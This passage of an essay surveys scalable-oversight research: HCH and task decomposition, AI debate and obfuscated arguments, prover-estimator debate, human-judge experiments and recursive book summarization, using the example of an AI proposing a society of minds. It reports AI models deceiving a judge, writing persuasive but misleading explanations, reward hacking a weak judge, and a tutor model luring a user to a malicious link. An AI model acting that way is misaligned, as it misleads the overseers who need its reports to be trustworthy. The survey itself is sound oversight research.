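Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the compute needed for s moves grows as s ln s. This holds only if each call handles a single move. If each call produces several moves, two answers count as votes for the same option only if their whole sequences match, and the compute needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

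The system also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs that the model had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reproduce wrong answers for that move in which the model read a stack upside down and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2.

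This partly answers Podlaskowski's doubt about keeping a very long series of steps in order. Each call wrote down everything the next one needed, as the woman does when she adds on paper. But as with column addition, the procedure was known in advance. The model had to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that left that disk alone. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this kind of execution from insight, which includes finding the strategy.

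They began to address the second problem with a system in which the model also proposes ways to split a task and votes on them. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95 percent of six-digit multiplications right. But multiplication also has a well-known procedure, and they leave open which tasks are hard to split.

### Do hard problems split?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are bad at splitting most hard problems into parts. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, but it is the best-known case against HCH. He sees HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Real bureaucracies often produce poor results even though most people in them are decent and want to help, because it is hard to coordinate people and to divide work into parts that make sense by themselves.

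One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what she wants, and her lawyer knows the law. He expects them to write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law would write alone, because neither can tell which parts of their own knowledge matter to the other. People have mostly failed to solve this problem, despite having had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to do so. He accepts that some work splits well, as production lines show, but argues that a plan which relies on splitting everything can fail because of a single part that doesn't split.

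Wentworth also cited an experiment that Ought ran in late 2018. Programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that one of them might have solved alone in 20 to 90 minutes. Each worked for ten minutes before handing over notes and code to someone new. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people.

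This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because fifteen of the puzzles never had more than five people working on them, the players had little practice at dividing up work, and a relay passes work along a line instead of branching like a tree. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a more relevant result, in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but nobody checked whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. The same could easily happen with the society if 5 million readers each describe two minds accurately and none considers whether the description as a whole is misleading.

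Wentworth's other argument is that the messages that reach the top of a very large tree may be selected for being gripping, whether or not they are true. Someone deep in the tree may ignore the question and instead argue that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is gripping, the next person passes it on. People at each level choose among the messages they receive, so the few that reach the top have been chosen many times. Wentworth thinks this can happen even if everyone is trying to help.

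A tree makes the problem worse because people have only a few minutes and often can't see how a helper reached an answer. In the model defined in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), for example, a called copy returns only its answer to the caller, without its working. Voting would stop a message that one reader in a thousand invents, but not a persuasive passage in the description itself, because every reader of that page would see it. An AI that wants approval for its proposal has a reason to write such a passage.

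The computer engineer Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, replied that Wentworth had relied too heavily on human institutions. People in real organizations have different interests, whereas copies of one person share the same goals. Real people are also expensive, so organizations have to limit how many they employ, while HCH can add any number of coordinators. Dai noted that when economists explain why firms and markets waste effort, they nearly always assume that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the waste in their models disappears.

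Wentworth answered that the main difficulty is information. Even people who want the same thing have to find out which work was useful and how much a request burdens someone else. He had worked at startups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though hardly anyone was playing politics. Another participant said that during the pandemic, his housemates trusted one another but still spent hours each week negotiating rules about what was safe. They then put a price on each unit of infection risk, and most of the negotiating stopped. The price helped because everyone could see from it how much their choices burdened the others, which they couldn't learn from good intentions alone.

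On the cost of labour, Wentworth replied that organizations would spend far more of their budgets on coordinators if more coordinators were all they lacked. He gave this argument less weight because good coordinators are very expensive and managers may avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence. He also accepted another participant's point that if every position in a tree uses the same model, the tree's designers have to work out a detailed way of cooperating only once, whereas a company has to teach it to every employee.

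Dai is probably right that copies would avoid much of what goes wrong in offices, and unlimited labour would help with the information problem too. Suppose a rule on page 12 million is harmless unless it is combined with a custom on page 40 million. HCH could compare every pair of parts and find the danger. A tree of real people or real models has to choose a tiny fraction of the 12.5 trillion pairs to compare, and the readers of those two pages have no reason to suggest comparing them. Someone higher up would have to suspect the danger from summaries that left out both the rule and the custom because each looked harmless.

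## Checking an explanation one step at a time

An AI that had read all 50 million pages could itself point out the danger. It would only need to quote the rule on page 12 million and the custom on page 40 million, and a person could read both pages in a few minutes and see how they combine. People can often check reasoning they would never have come up with. For example, many people can follow a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, though few could have invented one. So instead of asking a person to split the option into questions, we could ask the AI for a verdict and an explanation, and the person would only have to check the steps.

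### What an explanation contains

To explain a statement s, the AI gives a list of statements s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and adds one more:

sₙ₊₁ = "s₁ to sₙ together imply s"

Anyone who rejects s must also reject something on the list, either one of the facts or the claim that the facts support s. The AI can explain any item in the same way, including that claim, until every remaining statement is simple enough to check directly.

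Suppose the AI claims that nobody is trapped in the proposed society. It might explain this as follows:

- s₁: Any mind that asks to leave can leave within a day.
- s₂: Minds that leave have somewhere to live that is just as good.
- s₃: s₁ and s₂ together imply that nobody is trapped.

A person may accept s₁ and s₂ but doubt s₃, because the designers could have made minds that cannot want to leave. The AI would then have to explain s₃, perhaps by showing that some minds do ask to leave.

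A step can also be larger than it looks. To judge s₁, the person needs to know what counts as asking and as leaving, and the AI may have defined both terms many levels higher up. A good explanation lets the person judge each step with only a few earlier definitions in mind.

### Two AIs and one line of argument

A full explanation of a claim about the society could easily be longer than the description itself. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to check only a small part of the explanation. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because one AI wins only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

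In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks two AIs where to go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather, because the debate follows a single path through the possible arguments until it reaches a point the person can settle. If both AIs argue well, each will have directed the debate towards the weakest part of the other's case, so this one point is evidence about the rest. The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

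For the society, suppose the proposing AI claims that no group is worse off than today, meaning that the average life in every group is at least as good as a typical human life now. There are far too many possible groups to check, but the opposing AI, the critic, only has to name one. It names the million minds that repair the society's machines. The person rates lives from 0 to 100 and gives a typical human life 50. The proposer says that the repairers average 55, and the critic says 40. They could settle this as follows:

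1. The proposer gives one total for the first half million repairers and another for the rest, and the person checks that the two add up to 55 million.
2. The critic says which of the totals is too high.
3. The proposer splits that half in two, gives a total for each part, and the critic chooses again.

After 20 rounds, only one mind is left. The person reads the five pages about it and rates its life. If the critic is right, the proposer's ratings are 15 points too high on average, so in every round the ratings in at least one of the two halves must be too high by at least that much on average. A critic that always picks the worse half will end with a mind whose rating is at least 15 points too high, and even a rough judge should notice that. The person has done 20 additions and read five pages, while answering all the questions in the tree would have taken 158 years.

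Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. For a limit of 10¹⁰⁰, the debate would take about 333 rounds, and the judge would then test a single number. They also require that the judge understand how the AIs pick out each subset, and that the AIs be unable to fake the evidence, so the person has to see the real five pages.

### What the complexity theorem proves

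Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem in which an algorithm, H, replaces the person. H has to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If the AIs make the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the first AI can force a win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The first debater can win if it has an opening statement such that, for every reply, it has a further statement, and so on until the judge, H, answers yes. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. On its own, H could solve only problems that take polynomial time.

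The theorem assumes that someone chooses the judge, H, to suit the problem and that H never makes a mistake. It also assumes that the debaters always find the best possible statement, however much computing this takes. H needs only arithmetic to judge whether a number is prime, but nobody has shown that a person, or any algorithm, is a suitable H for judging whether a society is good. Irving and colleagues describe these complexity arguments only as analogies.

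A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), analyses a method in which the judge has to read very little. One debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its two inputs and its result, which take up log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation of s steps. For a trillion steps, this is 43 bits, or less than six typed characters. But everyone has to agree in advance which computation gives the answer. We could agree on one for the repairers' average rating, but not for whether the society is good.

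### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In 2020, Ought published an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. An employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about the film that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that it takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, and a colleague added quotes from the review to undermine the case. The judges, who had not seen the review, estimated how likely their step's conclusion was, given the evidence for that step.

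Ought compared three depths. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the claim and quotes supported the subclaims, which made about four steps per argument. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

| Depth | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Correct overall |
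|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the improvement is small. These figures also overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the cut-offs for each depth after seeing the data. It chose them to pass as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 percent of the passing claims true. With another reasonable cut-off at depth 2, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. The choice of cut-off mattered so much because participants disagreed widely about the same step.

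In eight of those nine false claims, the judges overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics. The colleague who wrote the rebuttal couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and they couldn't use a quote to describe a gap in someone else's argument.

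Some true claims failed because the evidence was spread out. One paragraph about a lonely woman's bad week made the film sound good, although no single sentence did.

Ought lists several other weaknesses. The employees who wrote the claims also built the arguments, knew what the experiment was for, and picked claims that suited a two-level argument. Some judges at depth 2 saw more text than those at depth 1, yet the results still don't show that the extra level helped. We can't conclude much about 50 million pages from four-step arguments about a single page, but I expect missing evidence to be harder to notice in a longer text.

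### Flaws that nobody can find

Ought's rebuttal writers sometimes knew what was wrong but couldn't express it. Barnes and Christiano reported a worse problem the same year in *Debate update*. They ran debates between people, many about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

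Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number X in the middle of the range of possible factors, and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and no factor above X. At least one of these statements is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and nobody has published a practical way to find one. Splitting the range again only repeats the problem. If the debate ends by checking one small range, that range will almost certainly contain no factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

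The honest debater can present the quick test as its own argument, but its opponent can reply that the proof behind the test must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this trick. They did not expect this in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long and one mistake could also make them fail. Constructing a dishonest argument turned out to be fairly mechanical. The debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the debater has probably assumed something false and substantial enough to support almost any conclusion.

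Checking steps at random helps only with some arguments. Suppose an explanation of the society has 5 million steps and a single fatal flaw. A person who checks 1,000 random steps has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding it. If instead the conclusion fails only when at least 1 percent of the steps are wrong, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding a mistake in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

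This matters because experts often know things that they can't prove to a layperson. A critic that has studied thousands of designs for societies might have good reason to expect that one with these rules will end in some form of slavery. But its reason may be a pattern it has learned rather than a short chain of steps. If it can't say who will be enslaved or which rule will cause it, a debate that requires it to name the faulty step will favour the proposer.

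### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's new estimates disagree with its previous one in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they disagree in the other direction. In the last round, the person's judgment replaces the new estimates.

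Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that each has a 90 percent chance of being true and that one of the ten is certainly false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. The prover can gain very little, even though the estimator never had to find the false subclaim. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep the prover's gain small with not much more computing than the prover, as long as each split is small. The bound on this computing contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in a split. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

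An honest prover also needs the split to be stable. If small errors in the estimates could change the conclusion, a dishonest estimator could defeat a correct argument by lowering every estimate slightly. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of changing, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. A low ρ means the conclusion is hard to overturn.

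Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The majority would disappear if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, turned out to be wrong. If someone picked that quarter at random, each favourable study would have a 1 in 4 chance of changing, so ε is 1/4. The conclusion would be certain to change, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

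The claim that no group in the society is worse off is much less stable. If the prover splits the groups into ten sets and claims that each set is fine, a single bad set makes the conclusion false. If each set has an ε chance of being the bad one, the conclusion has a 10ε chance of being false, so ρ is 10. This is the highest ρ a split into ten can have, because the conclusion can't change unless at least one of the ten answers does. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels, so seven levels would take on the order of 128 debates if ρ were 2 and ten million if it were 10.

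So the method suits claims such as "most of these minds live well" much better than "none of these minds is a slave", and many of our firmest moral convictions are like the second. When the split is unstable, an honest prover may lose with a true claim, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false one. The person might therefore turn down a good society, which is the safer mistake, but would not be led to accept a bad one.

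The result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, which is less reassuring to someone who has to decide once about one society. Second, the main proof originally failed because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Three new co-authors found and corrected the error in a revision dated July 2026.

### Recent experiments

Two recent studies asked people to judge debates between AIs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views about it and half held sceptical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Both studies also included sessions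 with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some and the wrong answer in others. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
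| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. Rahman and colleagues report on a smaller group of judges who began with the right answer and then heard a single adviser argue for the wrong one. Only 49 percent of them still had the right answer at the end. This is a good reason not to let the AI that proposes a society be the only one to explain it. But even after a debate, people were wrong 30 to 42 percent of the time, on questions far simpler than whether to create ten million minds.

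Results are less consistent when AI models replace the human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that may be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge tended to take its objections on trust. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

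A debater that learns to win may learn something other than finding flaws. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one. But in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but also prevented the critic from making complicated points.

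### When the person rejects the conclusion

The researchers in these experiments always knew the right answer, but nobody has a list of right answers to questions about values. Irving and colleagues ask whether debate could persuade people to give up mistaken moral feelings, and suggest testing debate on topics where people's unaided answers tend to be biased. But someone would first have to decide which moral feelings are mistaken.

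An explanation of a moral verdict also has to include a value judgment somewhere. If every fact on the list is purely descriptive, the value judgment is in the last item, the claim that these facts make the society good. A careful AI would state it separately:

- s₁: A society is acceptable if everyone in it would freely choose to stay.
- s₂: Everyone in the proposed society would freely choose to stay.
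- s₃: s₁ and s₂ together imply that the society is acceptable.

Suppose a woman accepts all three statements. She then learns that the minds spend their lives serving a few thousand owners and would choose to stay because their designers made them love serving. She finds the society appalling. The explanation shows that she can't consistently accept the statements and reject the conclusion, but it doesn't show whether she should give up one of them or accept the conclusion.

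There is a good case for giving up the premise. She accepted s₁ with familiar societies in mind, where nobody had designed the inhabitants to want their situation. Her earlier judgments all fit s₁, but they also fit a narrower principle that excludes such designs, just as sums of numbers below 57 fit both plus and quus. Her reaction to the servants may be the first evidence of which principle she holds. The AI also chose the premises, and because many principles sound right when stated in a sentence, it could have picked ones that lead to a particular verdict. A second AI might lead her to the opposite verdict from other principles she accepts just as readily. And if the explanation has many premises, she may find each one likely and still reasonably doubt that all are true.

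But she is reacting to a sentence about servants and owners rather than judging the society, because she can't take in 50 million pages. She did understand the premises completely. People are also prone to belief bias, which Irving and colleagues describe as judging an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Many people once accepted sound general principles about consent and representation but wrongly found it absurd that women should vote, which those principles implied. And if she dismisses every explanation whose conclusion she dislikes, explanations can only confirm what she already thought.

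I don't think either side wins in general, but she can often make progress by looking at a smaller case. She could imagine a village of fifty minds, designed to love serving two owners, and read everything about it. If she still finds it unacceptable, s₁ fails in a case she can judge as a whole, and she should revise it. If she accepts the village but the large society still appals her, then either size matters to her or she is reacting to something she can't picture, and she can't tell which from the village alone. The philosopher John Rawls used "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach after adjusting their principles and their judgments of cases until they fit together. But where she ends up may depend on which cases she considers, and here an AI would probably choose many of them.

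An ordinary debate could hide the conflict completely. The two AIs might agree on s₁ and argue only about s₂, until the one remaining question is whether a particular mind would choose to stay. The woman reads five pages and decides that it would, so the proposer wins. She has then approved the society, although no one asked her what she thinks of minds designed to serve. To prevent this, the debate would have to show her the value premises and the conclusion as well as the last disputed fact. It would also have to let the critic object that she would reject the conclusion if she understood it.

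## Questions that do not get small enough for a person to judge

A decomposition tree and a debate both end with someone reading a few pages and answering a question about them. The question may still be too large to judge, even when the pages are easy to read. This is Podlaskowski's input problem again. People may be able to solve it for the word "and" by comparing symbols one at a time, but they can't judge a life that way.

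### Short pages with large questions

Suppose a reader gets five pages about a mind that repairs machines, works twenty hours a day and owns nothing, and the leaf question is "Is this a good life for such a mind?" Owning nothing may be no hardship if nobody in the society owns anything and everyone shares, but if a few minds own everything, the repairer may be close to a slave. The reader can't judge this one life without knowing how the rest of the society lives.

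Asking whether twenty hours is too much work doesn't help, because the answer depends on what such minds need and what the others do. The reader could report only the number of hours. That question is small enough, but it is no longer about value, so someone higher up has to decide whether the number is acceptable.

Other questions, such as those about the condition in which the minds spend most of their existence, need a concept that no human has. A reader of the page about this condition can ask smaller questions, for example, whether the minds seek it out and try to prolong it. We rely on similar evidence to judge how animals feel. But heroin users also seek out and prolong a condition, and we know enough about craving to doubt that this makes it good for them. The reader would have to guess whether the new minds' condition is more like joy, more like craving, or like neither. An AI might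 be able to teach her the missing concept, which would be the best solution if it worked. But this would change the judge, and the decomposition reply was supposed to leave her as she is.

Sometimes the reader needs only one more page to judge the question. For example, "The mind is released after forty years" could mean that the others free it or that they delete it. This should be the easiest problem to fix, since another page explains "released" in terms she could understand. But she may not notice that she needs that page, because the sentence already seems to make sense.

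### Summarizing a book from the bottom up

The usual way to give people a view of the whole is to summarize the parts, then summarize the summaries, and so on up the tree. The best-known test of this is now five years old. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, in this way:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens. A typical book has about 200 of them.
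2. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees summaries of earlier passages.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. This continues until one summary is left, usually after three rounds of joining.

People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so they never had to read the book. Reading and summarizing a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

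For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent, but on average it did much worse than people. Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because they accumulated mistakes from every level. So good ratings for the small tasks are weak evidence that the final summary is good.

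Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events rather than a story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

A better model would avoid some of these mistakes, but Wu and colleagues suspected that splitting the book caused others. In a mystery, a detail may become important only 200 pages later, so the summary of its chapter may leave it out. Resentment between two characters may build up through remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary misses it even if it is a main theme of the book. These omissions can happen even when every chapter is summarized well.

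### Long texts in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Many models can now read 100,000 or more, enough for a short novel, but people still summarize in stages when a text is too long for the model. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses both this method and one in which the model revises a single running summary after each part.

In 2025, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* scored how faithful the sentences in book-length summaries were to the book. Accuracy was still poor, with scores ranging from 0.151 to 0.674, much lower than for short texts.

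*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries of 25 well-known books, written either from the full text or from memory. An AI judge usually preferred the summaries written from the text, but for a few works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, it often preferred the ones written from memory. The models had probably seen a lot of commentary on *Hamlet*, and no such commentary exists for a newly proposed society.

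Finding mistakes in a summary is also difficult. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this with 600 summaries of texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries contain errors, such as an invented event or a reversed cause. A model may have to compare chapters that are far apart to find an error, and the test was hard even for recent models such as GPT-5.2.

The best models at the end of 2026 are newer than any of these and probably make fewer mistakes. But 100,000 tokens is about 200 pages, and the description of the society is 50 million pages, 250,000 times as long. Cutting it to 50 pages takes six rounds of summarizing if each round makes the text ten times shorter, and nine if each makes it five times shorter. Even if the models made no mistakes, the final summary would leave out nearly everything in the description.

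### Deciding what matters

Wu and colleagues told raters that a summary should include only important things and omit nothing more important than what it included. Readers roughly agree on what is important in a novel. In a summary used to accept or reject a society, a detail is important if it bears on whether the society is good, so the summary's writer has to make value judgments.

Suppose one writer thinks only happiness matters and another cares most about freedom. The first writes a summary that reports the minds' moods and leaves out who assigns their work, and the second does the opposite. Both summaries could be accurate and still lead the same person to opposite verdicts.

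We can state what a safe summary would need. Let S(x) be the summary of a society x, and let V(x) be the correct verdict on x by the person's own values. She can rely on the summary only if, for any two societies x and y that might be described to her,

if S(x) = S(y), then V(x) = V(y)

In other words, societies with the same summary must deserve the same verdict. To check this, we would need to know V for societies that nobody can comprehend, which brings back Kripke's circle. The problem is less severe here because the person already knows part of what matters to her. She can tell the writers to keep anything about pain, force or death in the summary. That should catch most familiar harms, but it may miss one described in unfamiliar terms.

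Suppose the pages on each mind include the sentence "It is refreshed every thirty days." A reader who has to condense ten pages into one assumes this is maintenance and leaves it out, and the readers of the other leaves do the same. The final fifty pages describe ten million contented minds in a society built to last for centuries, and the woman who has to decide approves it without learning that the minds are refreshed.

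According to a technical page, refreshing a mind means deleting it and starting a new one under the same name. No mind lives longer than thirty days, and about 120 million end every year. When the woman learns this, she rejects the society, even though every sentence in the summary was true.

Another page could reverse her verdict again. She might learn, for example, that each new mind starts with all the memories of the old one, in which case refreshing may be closer to a night's sleep than to death. She can't tell from a summary how many such details she hasn't read.

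### Asking about omissions

The woman could respond to the summary by asking what happens to the minds' memories, or how long each of them lives, and sending the question back down the tree. Wu and colleagues tried something like this by rerunning the whole procedure with a question added at every step. In a sample of 100 questions about books and films, the new summaries contained correct answers to 29, while the ordinary ones contained correct answers to 10.

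This is a good reply to the objection that summaries lose details, because a detail that is unimportant in general may be needed to answer a particular question. But every question requires another pass through the whole text. For the society, that would take a thousand human readers another eight months, though AI readers could be much faster.

She also has to think of the question. The summary doesn't mention memory or death, so she has no particular reason to ask about either. She could ask more generally, "What did you leave out that would change my mind?" But the readers or the AI would have to know which details would change her mind, so she would be relying on their model of her values.

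Reading the original pages on a random sample of minds would help her catch common omissions, but she would probably miss rare ones, and she too might think "refreshed" meant maintenance. A critic like the one in a debate is more promising, if it can explain why an omission matters.

### The cost of answering in isolation

Letting every reader see more of the whole would reduce the problem of missing context, but a 2023 experiment shows that it also has a drawback. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of having an early model related to Claude 1.3 answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in the same text. In the third, it answered each subquestion separately, without seeing the original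 question, and then used those answers to choose a final one.

Researchers tested whether the model's reasoning was faithful, meaning that the written reasoning actually led to the answer. One test inserted a mistake into the reasoning. If the model still gave the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on the reasoning. Another test added misleading information to the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user.

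| Method | Correct answers | Answer changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost with a misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions answered together | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions answered in isolation | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Isolating the subquestions made the reasoning more faithful and much harder to mislead, but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with step-by-step reasoning. While developing the method, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to add examples to the prompt because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense by themselves. These numbers are weak evidence about current models, but the trade-off probably still exists. A reader who doesn't know which verdict the people at the top hope for can't slant her answer towards it, but she also lacks the context to know what "released"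 means in her question.

The trade-off is harder to manage for questions about values. With factual questions, we can use an answer key to check whether extra context improved the answers. But suppose a reader judges a page about a mind's daily work more harshly after learning that a few minds own all the others. She may now understand the page properly, or her anger at the owners may be distorting her view of a pleasant life. Without an answer key, we can't tell whether the context improved her judgment unless we already know what a good judgment of the page would be.

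### People judging parts with help from AI

Two studies from 2026 tested people who judged parts of a task with help from AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, reported the complete failure to detect deception mentioned earlier. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered them. People answered the subtasks on which the model was less than 80 percent confident, about a fifth of the total, and GPT-5-mini combined everything into a final answer. The comparison covered 122 questions on which the model had been especially unsure.

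| Type of question | Correct, people alone | Correct, with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Factual questions that require a search | 45% | 55% |
| Very hard specialist questions | 0% | 18.2% |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 28.3% | 26.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8.3% |
| Deception by an AI (three sets) | 17%, 57% and 100% | 0% in each |

The groups were small, with only 12 science questions, but the differences fit a pattern in which splitting helped when people could look up separate facts and hurt when they had to consider several constraints together. Even the success in reading comprehension is weak evidence about human judgment, because the model was confident about nearly every subtask and people answered only 0.5 percent of them.

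In one of the deception tasks, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away. This is worse than a leaf question that is too large, because none of the subtasks covered the tutor's behaviour, and all of them were small and seemed easy to answer.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall goal and explain how each subtask was relevant to it. The study covered 3,957 questions, each answered by three people. The most common answer was right 62.5 percent of the time when people worked alone and 64.5 percent when they had subtasks. But on questions that the model got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. People with subtasks did better overall because they agreed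 with the model more often when it was right, even though they corrected fewer of its mistakes. The study didn't assign people to the two conditions at random, so the subtasks may not explain the whole difference.

Xu and colleagues didn't find this drop. On questions that their model got wrong, people were right 19.3 percent of the time alone and 20.5 percent of the time with subtasks. The results of the two studies may differ because of how many of the subtasks the model answered. In the later study, it answered 96 percent of the subtasks in a set of questions about different cultures, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

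One example from the later study is close to a value judgment. A user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art, and people had to choose the better of two replies. The user had preferred reply A, and so did all three people who worked alone. The model's subtasks were to decide which reply was more empathetic and then which was "better overall", which repeated the original question. The model had already filled in B for both, and all three people who saw these subtasks chose B.

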